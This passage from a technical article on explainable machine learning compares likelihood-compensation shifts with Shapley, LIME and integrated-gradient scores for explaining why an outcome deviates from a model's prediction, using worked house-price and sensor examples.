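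The house-age model, f = 20 + 2a², has examples of both. The new house has a = −2 and a prediction of 28. If it sold for 22, the search increases a to −1, where the model predicts 22, so a shift of +1 gives a perfect fit. If it sold for 18, no age fits exactly, because the model never predicts less than 20. The search stops at the bottom of the curve, a = 0, with a shift of +2 and a remaining deviation of −2.

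The first shift gives the age at which the price would have been typical, while the second gives only the age at which it would have been least odd. Someone who sees the shift without the remaining deviation can't tell which one they have. The second is still informative because it shows that changing the age cannot explain the price, at least according to this model.

A slope of zero is more of a problem at the start of the search. Suppose a house of average age, a = 0, sold for 28 when the model predicted 20. The model predicts 28 at both a = −2 and a = 2, but its slope at a = 0 is zero, so a search starting there would not move. Starting from a small random δ avoids this, but the search then ends near +2 if δ is positive and near −2 if it is negative. Two runs on the same house could therefore give opposite explanations, one that it was too new for its price and the other that it was too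 old.

The search is also local by design. Idé and colleagues want only a solution close to the case, since a very different house would explain little. The search may therefore stop at a shift that fits better than those right around it, even if one slightly farther away would fit perfectly.

### Models that change in steps

The predictions of decision trees and random forests change in steps, so their exact slopes are zero almost everywhere. A search using those slopes would usually stop at its starting point, whatever the deviation.

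Suppose a tree predicts 29 for houses with r above 1 and 21 for the rest. The example house has r = 1.5, half a standard deviation above the jump, so the slope there is zero. Idé and colleagues instead fit a line to 1,000 random points around the house, much as LIME does, with a standard deviation of 1 in each feature. Many of these points fall below r = 1, and the fitted slope for rooms is about 2.8, so the search can move towards fewer rooms. With a standard deviation of only 0.1, practically none of the points would reach the jump and the slope would again be zero.

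Only the slope needs smoothing. The deviation always comes from the model's actual prediction at the shifted point, so smoothing can misdirect the search but can't make a bad fit look good. In this example, every r below 1 gives a perfect fit. The penalties are lowest at the nearest such value, so the best shift is just past −0.5.

In 2023, Idé and Abe replaced the fitted line with a more direct calculation. For each feature, they make a random move h, divide the change in the prediction by h, and average the results:

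slope for feature i ≈ average of [f(x + δ + h·eᵢ) − f(x + δ)] / h

Here eᵢ means that only feature i moves. The paper reports that ten moves per feature are enough, and that the calculation runs faster on many cases at once. Near a jump in the prediction, however, a single randomly drawn move can dominate the average of ten. For a house with r = 1.01, a move of −0.02 changes the prediction by −8, which gives a slope of 400.

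Both versions draw their random moves with a standard deviation of 1, which Idé and Abe describe as relatively large. The slope therefore summarizes the model's behaviour over a wide neighbourhood of the house, not just right next to it.

A wide neighbourhood probably also has a benefit, because slopes averaged over a wide area are less likely to pick up quirks of the model. Idé and Abe compare their method with adversarial training, which prepares a model for small input changes designed to make it fail. They point out that the two work in opposite directions, because an adversarial change turns a normal case into a large error, while a correcting shift removes a large error. But an attacker might also look for the smallest change that makes a model return a chosen number. In a flexible model with many features, the smallest change that gives a prediction of 21 could depend on a quirk that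 has nothing to do with houses.

### One shift for a group of cases

Sometimes the unusual thing is a whole day or a whole street. Likelihood compensation can then find one δ for all the cases together by averaging the first term of the objective over them:

(1/N) Σₜ [yₜ − f(xₜ + δ)]² / (2σₜ²) + (λ/2) Σᵢ δᵢ² + ν Σᵢ |δᵢ|

N is the number of cases, and each case t keeps its own features, outcome and σ. Every case moves by the same amount. A case with a smaller σ has more influence, because a given deviation is more surprising for that case.

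Idé's group analysed the office building this way, calculating one shift per day from 24 hourly readings so that the result described what was wrong with the day overall rather than at a particular hour. With the 2021 slope estimate, each round of the search takes about 24,000 queries, or 1,000 for each hourly reading. The 2023 estimate needs about 2,900, because it makes ten moves for each of the 12 features at each reading. Both are practical only if each query takes little compute, as the researchers assume.

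The method treats every feature as a number that can change by any amount, which is awkward for days of the week. The building data had a separate column for each day, containing 1 on that day and 0 otherwise. A shift can therefore turn a Thursday partly into a Saturday, which is impossible but still a useful hint.

Averaging can also hide anomalies. In a linear model where every case has the same σ and there is no L1 penalty, the single-case formula gives the shared shift once e is replaced by the average deviation. If one house sold for 8 less than predicted and another for 4 less, the average deviation is −6, and with a negligible λ the shared shift is (−0.96, +0.72). The example house and its twin have deviations of −8 and +8, which average to zero, so their shared shift is zero even though each has a large anomaly score and a clear shift of its own. The same could happen to a building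 that used too much electricity in the morning and too little in the evening. A shared shift is therefore most useful when the cases deviate in the same direction, which a user can check before running the search.

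## Can contribution scores explain a deviation?

Idé and Abe build their case against contribution scores on pairs like the example house and its twin, whose scores are the same although their deviations are −8 and +8. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. An explanation of a deviation has to depend on the observed outcome.
2. Integrated gradients, Shapley values and LIME give the same scores whatever the outcome was, even when the user applies them to the deviation instead of the prediction.
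3. So these scores do not explain deviations.

The second step is a theorem, while the first is a judgement about what counts as an explanation. Idé and Abe call a method deviation-agnostic if, for every model, every case, every feature and every number Δ,

A(x, y) = A(x, y + Δ)

where A is the score that the method gives to the feature. It is no surprise that scores for f(x) ignore y, since y appears nowhere in their formulas. But there is an obvious repair, which is to explain the function F(x, y) = f(x) − y instead. This is the deviation with its sign reversed. Idé and colleagues adapted LIME and Shapley values in this way for their 2021 experiments, to give the older methods a fair chance. The theorem shows that the repair changes nothing.

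### Where the outcome drops out

Integrated gradients use only the slopes of the function. Subtracting 21 from the house model lowers it by the same amount everywhere, so ∂F/∂xᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ. The average slope along the path and the distance from the baseline don't change, so the scores don't change. Averaging over many baselines doesn't help, because none of the averaged scores contains y.

Suppose the average house sold for exactly its predicted 20, so that F is 0 at the baseline. For the house that sold for 21, F is 29 − 21 = 8, so by the sum rule the contributions must add up to 8. The scores for rooms and poor households are still 6 and 3, which add up to 9. The other −1 comes from the price itself, which rose from 20 to 21 and enters F with a minus sign. For the twin, the sum is 6 + 3 − 17 = −8. The whole difference between the two houses comes from the price's contribution, which a method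 that scores only features leaves out.

For Shapley values, the calculation starts from the average of F with different sets of features fixed:

| Features fixed | F for the house (y = 21) | F for the twin (y = 37) |
|---|---|---|
| none | −1 | −17 |
| rooms | 5 | −11 |
| poor households | 2 | −14 |
| both | 8 | −8 |

Every number for the twin is 16 lower than the one beside it. Shapley values use only the differences within a column, which are the same for both houses, so both have scores of +6 and +3.

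LIME fits a linear model to the values of f(x[n]) − y at random points near the case. The user has only one observed price, so y is the same number at every point, and the squared error to minimize is

(1/N) Σₙ ( f(x[n]) − (y + β₀) − Σᵢ βᵢxᵢ[n] )²

The intercept β₀ can absorb any change in y. LIME's penalty applies to the slopes and not to the intercept, so this costs nothing and the best slopes stay where they were. (Idé and Abe infer that the best slopes are unique because the objective is convex. Convexity alone is not quite enough for that, but even if there were ties, the same slopes would tie for every y.)

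The theorem is therefore correct, but rather shallow. It assumes nothing about the model except that the scores exist, because it follows only from the fact that adding a constant to a function changes neither its slopes nor its differences.

### The same point with three outcomes

Idé and Abe illustrate the theorem with their test function, f = 2 cos(πx₁) cos(πx₂), for which they can write down every method's scores exactly. They put three cases at the same point, (½, 0), where the model predicts 0, and give them the outcomes 1, 0 and −1.

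Along the line x₂ = 0, the prediction falls from 2 at x₁ = 0 to −2 at x₁ = 1. The slope for x₂ is zero everywhere on this line, so the search moves only x₁. With negligible penalties, it stops where 2 cos(π(½ + δ₁)) equals the outcome, which gives

δ₁ = (1/π) arccos(y/2) − ½

| Outcome y | Deviation | Correcting shift | LIME | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | (−1/6, 0) | (−2π, 0) | (0, 0) |
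| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (−2π, 0) | (0, 0) |
| −1 | −1 | (+1/6, 0) | (−2π, 0) | (0, 0) |

LIME gives x₁ a large score even in the middle row, where there is no deviation to explain. For the Shapley values, Idé and Abe assume background data spread evenly over a symmetric range, so the average prediction is zero whenever at least one feature is free to vary. The two features therefore always split the prediction equally, and because the prediction here is zero, both Shapley values are zero even for the two anomalies. A user who looked only at the Shapley values would learn nothing about either anomaly.

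In their companion paper, Idé and Abe ran a version with only the outcomes 1 and −1 on ten random data sets of 100 points each. Again, only the correcting shift differed between the two cases. That paper prints a sine in place of the second cosine, which must be a misprint, because with a sine both slopes at (½, 0) would be zero and the search would have no starting direction.

The test illustrates the theorem but can't add much to it, since varying y can't change a formula that doesn't contain y. It also doesn't show that the shift finds the true cause. Idé and Abe hold that an ideal method would give a strong signal to x₁ alone, because they attribute both anomalies to a shift in x₁. But the set-up contains only a point and an outcome, so someone could just as well have measured x₁ correctly and misread the outcome by 1.

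### Scores for the squared error

The proofs rely on one property of f(x) − y, which is that the outcome stands alone as a separate term. The squared error does not have this property:

(y − f(x))² = y² − 2y·f(x) + f(x)²

The middle term multiplies the outcome y by the prediction, so y no longer cancels. The squared error is also a natural target because, divided by 2σ², it is the part of the anomaly score that depends on the deviation, and so it is why the house was flagged.

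Take the average house as the baseline again, and work out the squared error with different features fixed:

| Features fixed | Prediction | Squared error, y = 21 | Squared error, y = 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20 | 1 | 289 |
| rooms | 26 | 25 | 121 |
| poor households | 23 | 4 | 196 |
| both | 29 | 64 | 64 |

For the house that sold for 21, rooms raise the squared error by 24 if they are added first and by 60 if they are added second, so their Shapley value is the average, +42. Poor households raise it by 3 or 39, which averages to +21. For the twin, the same calculation gives −150 for rooms and −75 for poor households.

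So these Shapley values do change with the outcome, and they make sense. The first house sold for about the average price. Taking its rooms and neighbours into account moved the prediction away from that price, so both features increased the error. The twin sold for far more than average, and the same two features moved the prediction towards its price, though not far enough.

*qshap* is a software package for models made of many small decision trees. Its documentation (Jiang, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives a feature's share of one case's squared error as the sum of its ordinary Shapley value multiplied by −2y, where y is the case's actual outcome, and its Shapley value for the squared prediction. For rooms, the ordinary value is 6 and the value for the squared prediction is 294. The first house gets 294 − 2 × 21 × 6 = 42, and the twin gets 294 − 2 × 37 × 6 = −150. *Fast Calculation of Feature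 Contributions in Boosting Trees* (2024), which introduced the underlying method, gives the same decomposition.

Scores of this kind were in use before Idé's group published its first paper on them. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, used them to monitor a model that predicts the length of hospital procedures from 2,185 features. They trained the model on one year of records and simulated its use over the next three. Two-thirds of the way through the data, they deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but the share of the error attributed to the "room 6" feature changed visibly when the swap began.

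The same plots exposed two problems that nobody had planted. One was a temporary configuration fault in the medical records, which caused a spike in the error share of general anaesthesia. The other was a slow drift. Knowing that a patient had atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, improved the predictions at first but eventually made them worse, because new technology and staffing had changed how long the treatment took.

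*Conditional expectation network for SHAP* (2023) extends the idea to the Poisson deviance, a measure of error that suits outcomes that are counts. It divides up the deviance for each case separately, and 1,000 cases take about a minute on an ordinary laptop. Averaging the scores of single cases over a whole data set measures how much each feature contributes to the model's accuracy, as *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) explains. The average can hide differences between cases. In the California Housing example of Jiang and colleagues, median income is by far the most useful feature, accounting for 0.47 of the model's total R² of 0.76. (R² is the fraction of the variation in outcomes that the model captures.) Yet income made the prediction worse for two of the first six districts in the table.

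The conclusion that contribution scores cannot explain a deviation is therefore too broad. It holds for scores of the prediction and of the plain difference f(x) − y, but not for Shapley values as such. Still, a score can depend on the outcome and explain the deviation badly. For an additive model with a single baseline house, the loss scores reduce to

ordinary Shapley value × (prediction + baseline prediction − 2y)

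The bracket is 49 − 2y for this house, which gives the following scores at different sale prices:

| Sale price | Deviation | Rooms | Poor households |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | −8 | +42 | +21 |
| 24.5 | −4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 29 | 0 | −54 | −27 |
| 37 | +8 | −150 | −75 |

A house that sells for exactly its predicted price gets large scores, while one that sells for 4.5 less gets scores of zero. The sign changes at 24.5, halfway between the baseline prediction and the model's prediction, so the sign does not show whether a house sold for too little or too much. Both scores are negative at 26 and at 32, although the first price is 3 below the prediction and the second is 3 above. The scores measure whether knowing a feature brought the prediction closer to the outcome than the baseline was. A hospital needs this to find which column of its data has gone bad, but it is less useful to somebody asking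 why a price is 8 too low.

The scores also depend on the choice of baseline. If the background is a whole population of houses, one convention squares the error of the average prediction, as above, while another averages the squared errors. With two uncorrelated features, the second convention changes the scores for the same house from (+42, +21) to (+26, +12).

Above all, a loss score doesn't show how much a feature would have to change. The +42 for rooms is in units of squared price and can't be converted into a number of rooms without going back to the model. For the twin, a score of −150 means its rooms helped the prediction. That score alone doesn't give the correcting shift of +1.28, which means the house would need about 1.28 more standard deviations of rooms to be worth 37.

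### Is the shift only a slope times a deviation?

The first step of the argument is also open to question. An explanation of a deviation must depend on the outcome, but it doesn't follow that every part of the explanation must. Someone who reads LIME's scores nearly always knows the price and the prediction too, and the three together distinguish the house from its twin.

In a linear model, the shift is the list of slopes multiplied by one number. With negligible penalties, the house's shift is (4, −3) × (−0.32), and the twin's is (4, −3) × (+0.32). Anyone with LIME's output and the deviation could calculate these shifts by hand, so likelihood compensation adds only that number to what LIME already provides.

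That number is useful because its sign shows whether the house has too many or too few rooms for its price, and its size, combined with a feature's slope, determines how far that feature moves. But it doesn't help identify which feature is responsible, because the ratio between the features' shifts doesn't depend on the deviation. In the house model, rooms always move 4/3 as far as poor households, whatever the house or price. A district with a wrongly recorded poverty figure therefore gets shifts in the same proportions as one with a wrongly recorded room count.

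The way Idé and Abe display their results makes this more noticeable. To compare methods side by side, they divide each case's shifts by the largest one, so that the top feature always has a score of 1 or −1. In a linear model without an L1 penalty, this removes the size, and the only thing left that LIME did not supply is the sign of the deviation. (An L1 penalty loosens the fixed ratio a little, because the feature with the smaller slope drops out first when the deviation is small.)

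Their sinusoidal test does not answer this objection, even though its function is nonlinear. Dividing the deviation of 1 by the slope of −2π gives a shift of −0.159, and the exact answer is −1/6, or −0.167. The two are close because (½, 0) lies where the wave is straightest, midway between a peak and a trough. An outcome of 1.9 would have been a better test, because dividing the deviation by the slope then gives a shift of −0.30, while the correct shift is −0.40.

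The search is most useful when the function is curved, first because it gives a more accurate distance than dividing the deviation by the slope. In 2021, Idé and colleagues used another function, the "Mexican Hat", which has a round peak surrounded by a shallow trough. They placed a case on the slope of the peak, one unit from the centre, and compared outcomes of 0.2 and 0. LIME's score was −0.29 for both. Given that slope, the prediction works out at about 0.10, and the exact shifts are −0.34 (towards the peak) for the outcome of 0.2 and +0.41 (away from it) for the outcome of 0. Dividing by the slope would give −0.36 and +0.33. The second figure is too small because the function flattens out on the way down.

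The peak is about 0.32 high, so no input would make an outcome of 0.5 typical. The search stops at the peak and leaves a deviation of about 0.18. A slope doesn't show this limit. Dividing 0.40 by −0.29 gives a shift of −1.4, which looks usable but goes past the peak and down the other side.

With two or more features, curvature can also change which of them comes first. Suppose a model prices houses as f = 20 + 4r + 2a², where r is rooms and a is age, both standardized. A house with r = 0 and a = 0.5 has a prediction of 20.5 and slopes of 4 for rooms and 2 for age. The shortest shifts that reach two different sale prices are:

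| Sale price | Deviation | Shift in rooms | Shift in age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21.6 | +1.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| 35.7 | +15.2 | +0.8 | +2.0 |

Rooms move further than age for the small deviation, in line with their slopes, but age moves much further for the large one, because the price rises more and more steeply as a house gets older. The outcome therefore affects which feature the explanation singles out. LIME ranks rooms first in both cases, and no multiple of (4, 2) would put age first.

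The advantage of the search over a calculation with a slope and a subtraction therefore depends on how nonlinear the model is between the case and the nearest point that fits. It is small when the deviation is small and the model is nearly linear. But people investigate large deviations, and the models they use on tabular data are often trees, whose predictions change in steps. A user can check with little computation whether the slopes are enough, by using them to compute the shift, querying the model at the shifted point and comparing the prediction with the outcome.

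### An older version in process monitoring

Engineers who monitor chemical plants had a similar dispute over contributions and corrections more than a decade earlier. A plant may have dozens of sensors whose readings rise and fall together. Engineers use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few directions along which normal readings vary, then reconstruct each new set of readings from those directions. If the squared distance between the readings and their reconstruction is large, something is wrong. The traditional way to find the source is a contribution plot, which shows how much of that squared distance each sensor accounts for.

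The plot can point to the wrong sensor. For example, a plant might have three sensors, A, B and C, whose normal readings are always in the proportion 1 : 1 : 4. If the true values are all zero but C is faulty and reads 18, the closest readings that fit the pattern are (4, 4, 16). This leaves errors of −4 for A, −4 for B and 2 for C, so the two working sensors have larger errors in absolute size than the faulty one.

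| Sensor | Share of the squared error | Reduction from correcting this sensor alone |
|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 16.9 |
| B | 16 | 16.9 |
| C (faulty) | 4 | 36 |

The contribution plot assigns the largest contributions to A and B because C dominates the pattern and its reading shifts the reconstruction. The last column shows how far the total error of 36 would fall if one sensor's reading could be changed freely. Lowering C by 18 removes the error completely, while the best possible change to A or B removes less than half of it.

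This second measure is the reconstruction-based contribution, which Alcala and Qin proposed in 2009 as an alternative to the traditional plot in *Reconstruction-based contribution for process monitoring*. Like likelihood compensation, it computes the correction that would make the readings look normal, but it corrects one variable at a time. The score is the resulting improvement, and the size of the correction (here 18) is a by-product.

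Alcala and Qin proved that scoring each sensor by how much error its correction removes guarantees a correct diagnosis when a single sensor has a large fault, whereas traditional contributions do not. If the fault is much larger than the ordinary variation in the readings, correcting the faulty sensor removes almost all of the error. No other correction can remove more than the whole error, so no other sensor can get a higher score.

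The guarantee holds only for a large fault in a single sensor. When the fault is modest, ordinary variation can change the ranking, and the earlier conference paper, *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring*, gives simulations for that case, not a proof. If two sensors fail together, correcting either one leaves an error behind, so the argument no longer applies. Healthy sensors also get scores well above zero, as A and B do here, and this smearing gets worse when sensors are strongly correlated. The original method is for linear models, but Alcala and Qin later developed a version for nonlinear ones in *Reconstruction-Based Contribution for Process Monitoring with Kernel Principal Component Analysis*.

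Shapley values can also explain a deviation, provided the target is the squared error. Takeishi (2019), in *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection*, tested them on a table of cars with 11 features, such as price, weight and engine size. In each of 957 trials, he replaced one of a car's values with the highest value of that feature in the test data. When he altered a car's weight, for example, the feature with the largest raw error was engine size. Over all the trials, the Shapley values identified the altered feature more reliably than the raw errors did. He knew the right answer in each trial because he had planted the anomaly himself, whereas the right answer usually isn't known for outliers in house prices.

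In regression, the guarantee doesn't single out a feature when applied to the correcting shift. Three sensors that follow one common pattern provide two independent checks on each other, and only a correction to the faulty one satisfies both. A house and its price provide only one check, whether the prediction matches the price. Changing only the value for rooms, or only the value for poor households, can remove the whole squared error, so every feature with a non-zero slope ties for first place.

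Suppose a clerk made exactly one mistake with the house that sold for 21, entering −1 for poor households when the true value was 1.67. With the right value, the model would have predicted 21. Likelihood compensation still returns (−1.28, +0.96), moving the correctly recorded feature further than the wrong one, because that is the smallest change that gives a good fit.

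## Why there is more than one shift, and how certain it is

The shift that would correct the clerk's mistake, (0, +2.67), fits the price exactly as well as the one that likelihood compensation returned, (−1.28, +0.96). The model predicts 21 after any shift that satisfies

4δᵣ − 3δₛ = −8

where δᵣ is the shift in rooms and δₛ the shift in poor households. Infinitely many shifts do. One is (−2, 0), which leaves the neighbourhood alone. Another is (−2.75, −1), which moves the house to a neighbourhood with even fewer poor households and removes extra rooms to make up for it.

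The penalties break the tie. The L2 penalty selects the shortest shift, (−1.28, +0.96), while the L1 penalty is lowest at (−2, 0), where the absolute changes add up to 2 instead of 2.24. One unit of rooms changes the prediction by 4 and one unit of poor households by only 3, so it is cheaper to put the whole shift into rooms. If both penalties are weak enough for the fit to be practically perfect, only the ratio of their weights matters:

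| ν/λ (L1 weight over L2 weight) | Rooms | Poor households |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.28 | +0.96 |
| 0.5 | −1.34 | +0.88 |
| 3 | −1.64 | +0.48 |
| 6 or more | −2.00 | 0 |

The zero in the last row is not evidence that the poverty figure is right, but someone who sees only that row will probably check only the room count. Every exact shift involves fewer rooms, more poor households, or both, and choosing between those requires information from outside the model. An easy safeguard is to report the single-feature shifts, −2 and +2.67, next to the combined one.

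### The choice of units

"Shortest" also depends on the units. Suppose one standard deviation is one room for r and 7 percentage points for s. Here is the shortest shift when the search uses different units:

| Units in the search | Rooms | Poor households |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | −1.28 | +6.7 points |
| Rooms and percentage points | −1.98 | +0.2 points |
| Rooms and fractions from 0 to 1 | −0.02 | +18.5 points |

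All three lower the prediction by 8. Without standardizing, the amount attributed to each feature would depend on whether the table records a share of 12% as 12 or as 0.12.

Standardizing removes that accident, but the user still has to decide whose standard deviations to use. If the user's cases come from a city where the share of poor households varies twice as much, the shortest shift becomes −0.62 rooms and +12.9 points. With the L1 penalty alone, the whole shift would now be in the share of poor households instead of rooms, although the model, the house and the price are the same.

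Integrated gradients and Shapley values don't have this problem. In the house model, each score is a distance multiplied by a slope, so the units cancel and rooms contribute +6 whatever unit is used. But LIME's slopes do change with the units.

### Penalties as beliefs

The penalties act as a prior belief about the shift, as Idé and colleagues intended. Kinjo (2026), in *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations*, proves more generally that minimizing a misfit plus a distance gives the same answer as finding the most probable point of a distribution whose prior is exp(−distance). This holds because whatever minimizes a quantity also maximizes the exponential of its negative. A squared distance corresponds to a Gaussian prior, and a sum of absolute changes corresponds to a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero.

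The result identifies the assumption behind the penalty but doesn't show that it is true. Applying the same penalty to every standardized feature assumes that a shift of one standard deviation is equally plausible in every column. That is wrong if an inspector has just counted the rooms. The penalty on rooms should then be so high that only the value for poor households can change. The shift becomes (0, +2.67), which is the right answer in the clerk's case.

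The papers don't use the penalties this way. For Boston Housing, Idé and Abe chose λ = 0.5 and ν = 0.1 so that the entropy of the shifts, a measure of how evenly they spread over the features, roughly matched that of integrated gradients. They tuned the California Housing penalties the same way. For the office building, the experts' preferences determined the penalties. The number of features that seem responsible therefore depends partly on integrated gradients, which Idé and Abe consider unsuitable for the task, or on how long a list the reader wanted. These choices are reasonable for making a readable chart, but they don't test whether the chart identifies the right features.

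### Generative perturbation analysis

In a 2023 KDD paper, Idé and Abe replaced the single shift with a probability distribution. Their method, generative perturbation analysis, starts from a Gaussian prior in which every δᵢ has mean zero and variance 1/λ. It then treats the price as f(x + δ) plus noise.

The size of the noise is uncertain too. Instead of fixing σ, they give 1/σ² a gamma distribution, a common choice for positive quantities, with parameters a and b. Averaging over all possible noise levels turns the Gaussian likelihood into a Student-t, which has heavier tails:

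p(y | x, δ) ∝ { 1 + [y − f(x + δ)]² / (2b) }^−(a + ½)

Multiplying this by the prior gives the probability of each shift once the price is known. The most probable shift minimizes

(a + ½) ln{ 1 + [y − f(x + δ)]² / (2b) } + (λ/2) Σᵢ δᵢ² + λν Σᵢ |δᵢ|

where the last term is an L1 penalty that Idé and Abe add to the prior. (The letters here follow the earlier formulas. The original paper writes η for λ, and uses λ for 1/σ².)

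The pull towards the observed price keeps growing with the remaining deviation under a Gaussian, but under the Student-t it peaks at a deviation of √(2b) and then weakens, since a price further off than that may just be noise.

The result is a joint distribution over all features, which nobody can read off a chart when there are 13 of them. Idé and Abe want one curve per feature. The standard technique, variational inference, approximates the joint distribution by a product of separate curves, and each curve requires averaging over all the other features. They consider this too slow for people who click through one case after another. Their shortcut is to hold the other features at their most probable shifts and vary only one:

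qₖ(δₖ) ∝ Q(δ₁\*, …, δₖ, …, δ_M\*)

Here Q is the joint distribution, and the stars mark the most probable shift. The paper suggests calculating the curve at about 100 points and rescaling it so the probabilities add up to 1.

The curves can show alternatives that a single search misses. For the house of average age that sold for 28, the search ended at either +2 or −2 depending on its random start, and the curve has a peak at each of these values.

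Alternatives that involve several features are easier to miss. Idé and Abe suggest a chart that extends to about 1.1 times the largest component of the best shift. For the house that sold for 21, the chart would run from −1.4 to +1.4, so it would not show the rooms-only shift of −2.

### What a flat curve means

If the model ignores a feature, moving that feature doesn't change the fit, so its curve is just the prior. Idé and Abe used λ = 0.1 for Boston Housing, which gives a prior standard deviation of 3.2. Without the L1 term, such a curve falls by only 9% between the centre and the edge of a chart that ends at 1.4, so it looks flat. This means that the price carried no information about the feature's shift.

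This also means that a wide spread of possible shifts does not show that a feature is important. Kinjo simulated data with ten features, three of which had no effect on the outcome, and drew 3,000 shifts from the resulting distribution. The three irrelevant features still moved by 0.77 to 0.81 on average, about what the prior alone would produce. One relevant feature moved by 1.04, but two others moved by 0.84 and 0.76. Kinjo advises comparing each feature with the irrelevant ones, which is harder with real data because nobody knows which those are.

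A curve can also be flat for a feature that matters elsewhere. In the test function 2 cos(πx₁) cos(πx₂), both features have equal influence overall. But at the point (½, 0) with an outcome of 0, changing x₂ leaves the prediction at 0, so the curve for x₂ shows only the prior.

### The comparison with BayLIME

BayLIME is a Bayesian version of LIME that gives a probability distribution for each slope. Idé and Abe compared it with their own method on the most anomalous Boston district. In their method's curves, the number of rooms and the share of low-income residents stood out, while less informative features had flatter curves. The curves had steps because the model was a random forest. BayLIME's curves differed in position but all had the same width.

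Idé and Abe trace this to BayLIME's formula for the variance, which in the notation used here is

1 / (λ + N/σ²)

where N is the number of random points around the case. The model f does not appear. With λ = 0.5, σ = 1 and the 10 points that they used, the standard deviation is 0.31 for every feature of every model. With 1,000 points it would be 0.03.

They are right that such a width gives no information about which features matter. The comparison is a little unfair, though. The formula assumes that the random points spread evenly in every direction, which can't be true of 10 points in a table with more than 10 features. An exact calculation would give different widths, but the differences would come from the random draw, not the model. BayLIME's curves also describe the uncertainty of a slope, whereas the other curves describe a shift.

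### How wide should the curves be?

The width of Idé and Abe's curves depends on the model and on a setting they adjusted by eye. Their usual estimate of the noise gave curves with a blunt peak around zero, so they divided the noise variance by a factor, 10 by default, as if there had been more cases like the one under study. When a curve looked inconsistent with the best shift, they lowered the factor or strengthened the prior.

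In the house model with σ = 2, λ = 0.5 and Gaussian noise, dividing the variance by 10 reduces the standard deviation of the rooms curve from 0.47 to 0.16. The curves are therefore useful for comparing features, but not as calibrated probabilities.

The shortcut of holding the other features still causes a larger problem. Take the house again, with Gaussian noise of variance 1, λ = 0.5 and no L1 penalty. The probability of a shift is then proportional to

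exp{ −½ [ (8 + 4δᵣ − 3δₛ)² + 0.5(δᵣ² + δₛ²) ] }

The most probable shift is (−1.25, +0.94). If the shift in poor households is held at +0.94, the only squared term left is 16.5δᵣ², so the shift in rooms has a variance of 1/16.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The method draws the resulting curve, which is a slice through the joint distribution.

The uncertainty about rooms when poor households can also vary is the marginal distribution. The squared terms have coefficients of 16.5 and 9.5, and half the coefficient of the product δᵣδₛ is −12. Inverting the matrix of these numbers gives

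variance of δᵣ = 9.5 / (16.5 × 9.5 − 12²) = 0.745

and a standard deviation of 0.86, more than three times as large.

| | Best shift | Slice | Marginal | Marginal without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms | −1.25 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Poor households | +0.94 | 0.32 | 1.14 | 1.13 |

The slice and the marginal differ because a smaller shift in rooms can be offset by a larger shift in poor households, and the price still fits. The slice doesn't allow for this trade-off. On it, a shift of zero in rooms is five standard deviations from the best value, so a reader would conclude that the room count must be wrong. But zero is the true shift in the clerk's case, and it is only about one and a half standard deviations away on the marginal.

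The last column shows that a perfectly accurate price would hardly reduce the uncertainty. Nearly all of it arises because many shifts fit, and only the prior limits it. Lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.05 raises the marginal standard deviation for rooms to 2.7 but leaves the slice standard deviation at 0.25.

The full variational calculation wouldn't fix this. For a Gaussian, a product of separate curves has exactly the same widths as the slices, because it can't represent the exchange between features.

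Kinjo draws random shifts from the prior, weights each by how well it reaches the target, and resamples them in proportion to those weights. This took 20,000 candidates with two features and 35,000 with ten. If a black-box model takes little compute to query, its owner can practically do this for one important case, but not for interactive use.

Kinjo's samples also show why an average is a poor summary of the possible shifts. In a simulation with two features, the shifts that reached the target formed separate, curved groups. The average shift fell between the starting point and the main group, and missed the target with a squared error of 3.65, compared with 0.01 for a direct search. The house of average age is a simpler example, because its shifts of −2 and +2 average to zero.

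### Contribution scores vary too

SHAP scores have a similar problem when the software estimates them from a sample of background data. With 100 randomly chosen background houses, the average number of rooms has a standard deviation of 0.1 from sample to sample. The score for rooms therefore varies by about 0.4 around 6, and the score for poor households by about 0.3 around 3. This variation is too small to change the order of these two features, but it would often reverse the order of two features with scores of 6.0 and 5.8.

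In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They ran SHAP five times on the same model and the same case, each time with a different background sample of 100 rows. For a neural network trained on 36,000 credit records, the most important feature differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. A better sampling method reduced this to 32.0%. On two much smaller datasets, the feature that usually ranked first did so in 96% to 97% of runs. All the models were classifiers, and the credit example was among the least stable, so the figures may not apply to house prices.

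Replacing the background data with a few cluster centres made the scores more repeatable, but these scores often disagreed with those based on the full data. Small changes in the scores were enough to reorder the features, so a small distance between score vectors could hide a change in ranking. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the distribution over several runs, much as Idé and Abe do for shifts.

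Kim and colleagues list Bayesian and bootstrap methods, from 2019 onwards, for putting error bars on contribution scores. But *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) found no existing method for putting confidence intervals on the average absolute SHAP score, which is probably the most common summary of a feature's importance.

Once the user has fixed the background data, more computing brings SHAP scores closer to a single answer. For shifts, more computing won't help choose between (−1.28, +0.96) and (−2, 0), because both are exact. But choosing the background data for SHAP is much like choosing the penalty for shifts. Neither the model nor the case determines the choice, and a different one can change which feature comes first.

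Retraining the model affects both kinds of explanation. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) reports that small changes to the training data can greatly alter some individuals' Shapley values, even when the tree structure stays the same, and proposes giving a range instead of a single number. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) surveys the same problem for counterfactual explanations, which can stop working after a small change in the model. Some methods it covers look for changes to the input that are likely to survive retraining, and others return a whole region of valid changes.

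Kinjo tested this on monthly Google searches for the manga *One Piece*, using two features. With a single model, all the sampled shifts came close enough to the target. When Kinjo combined three models of similar accuracy, the share fell to 83%.

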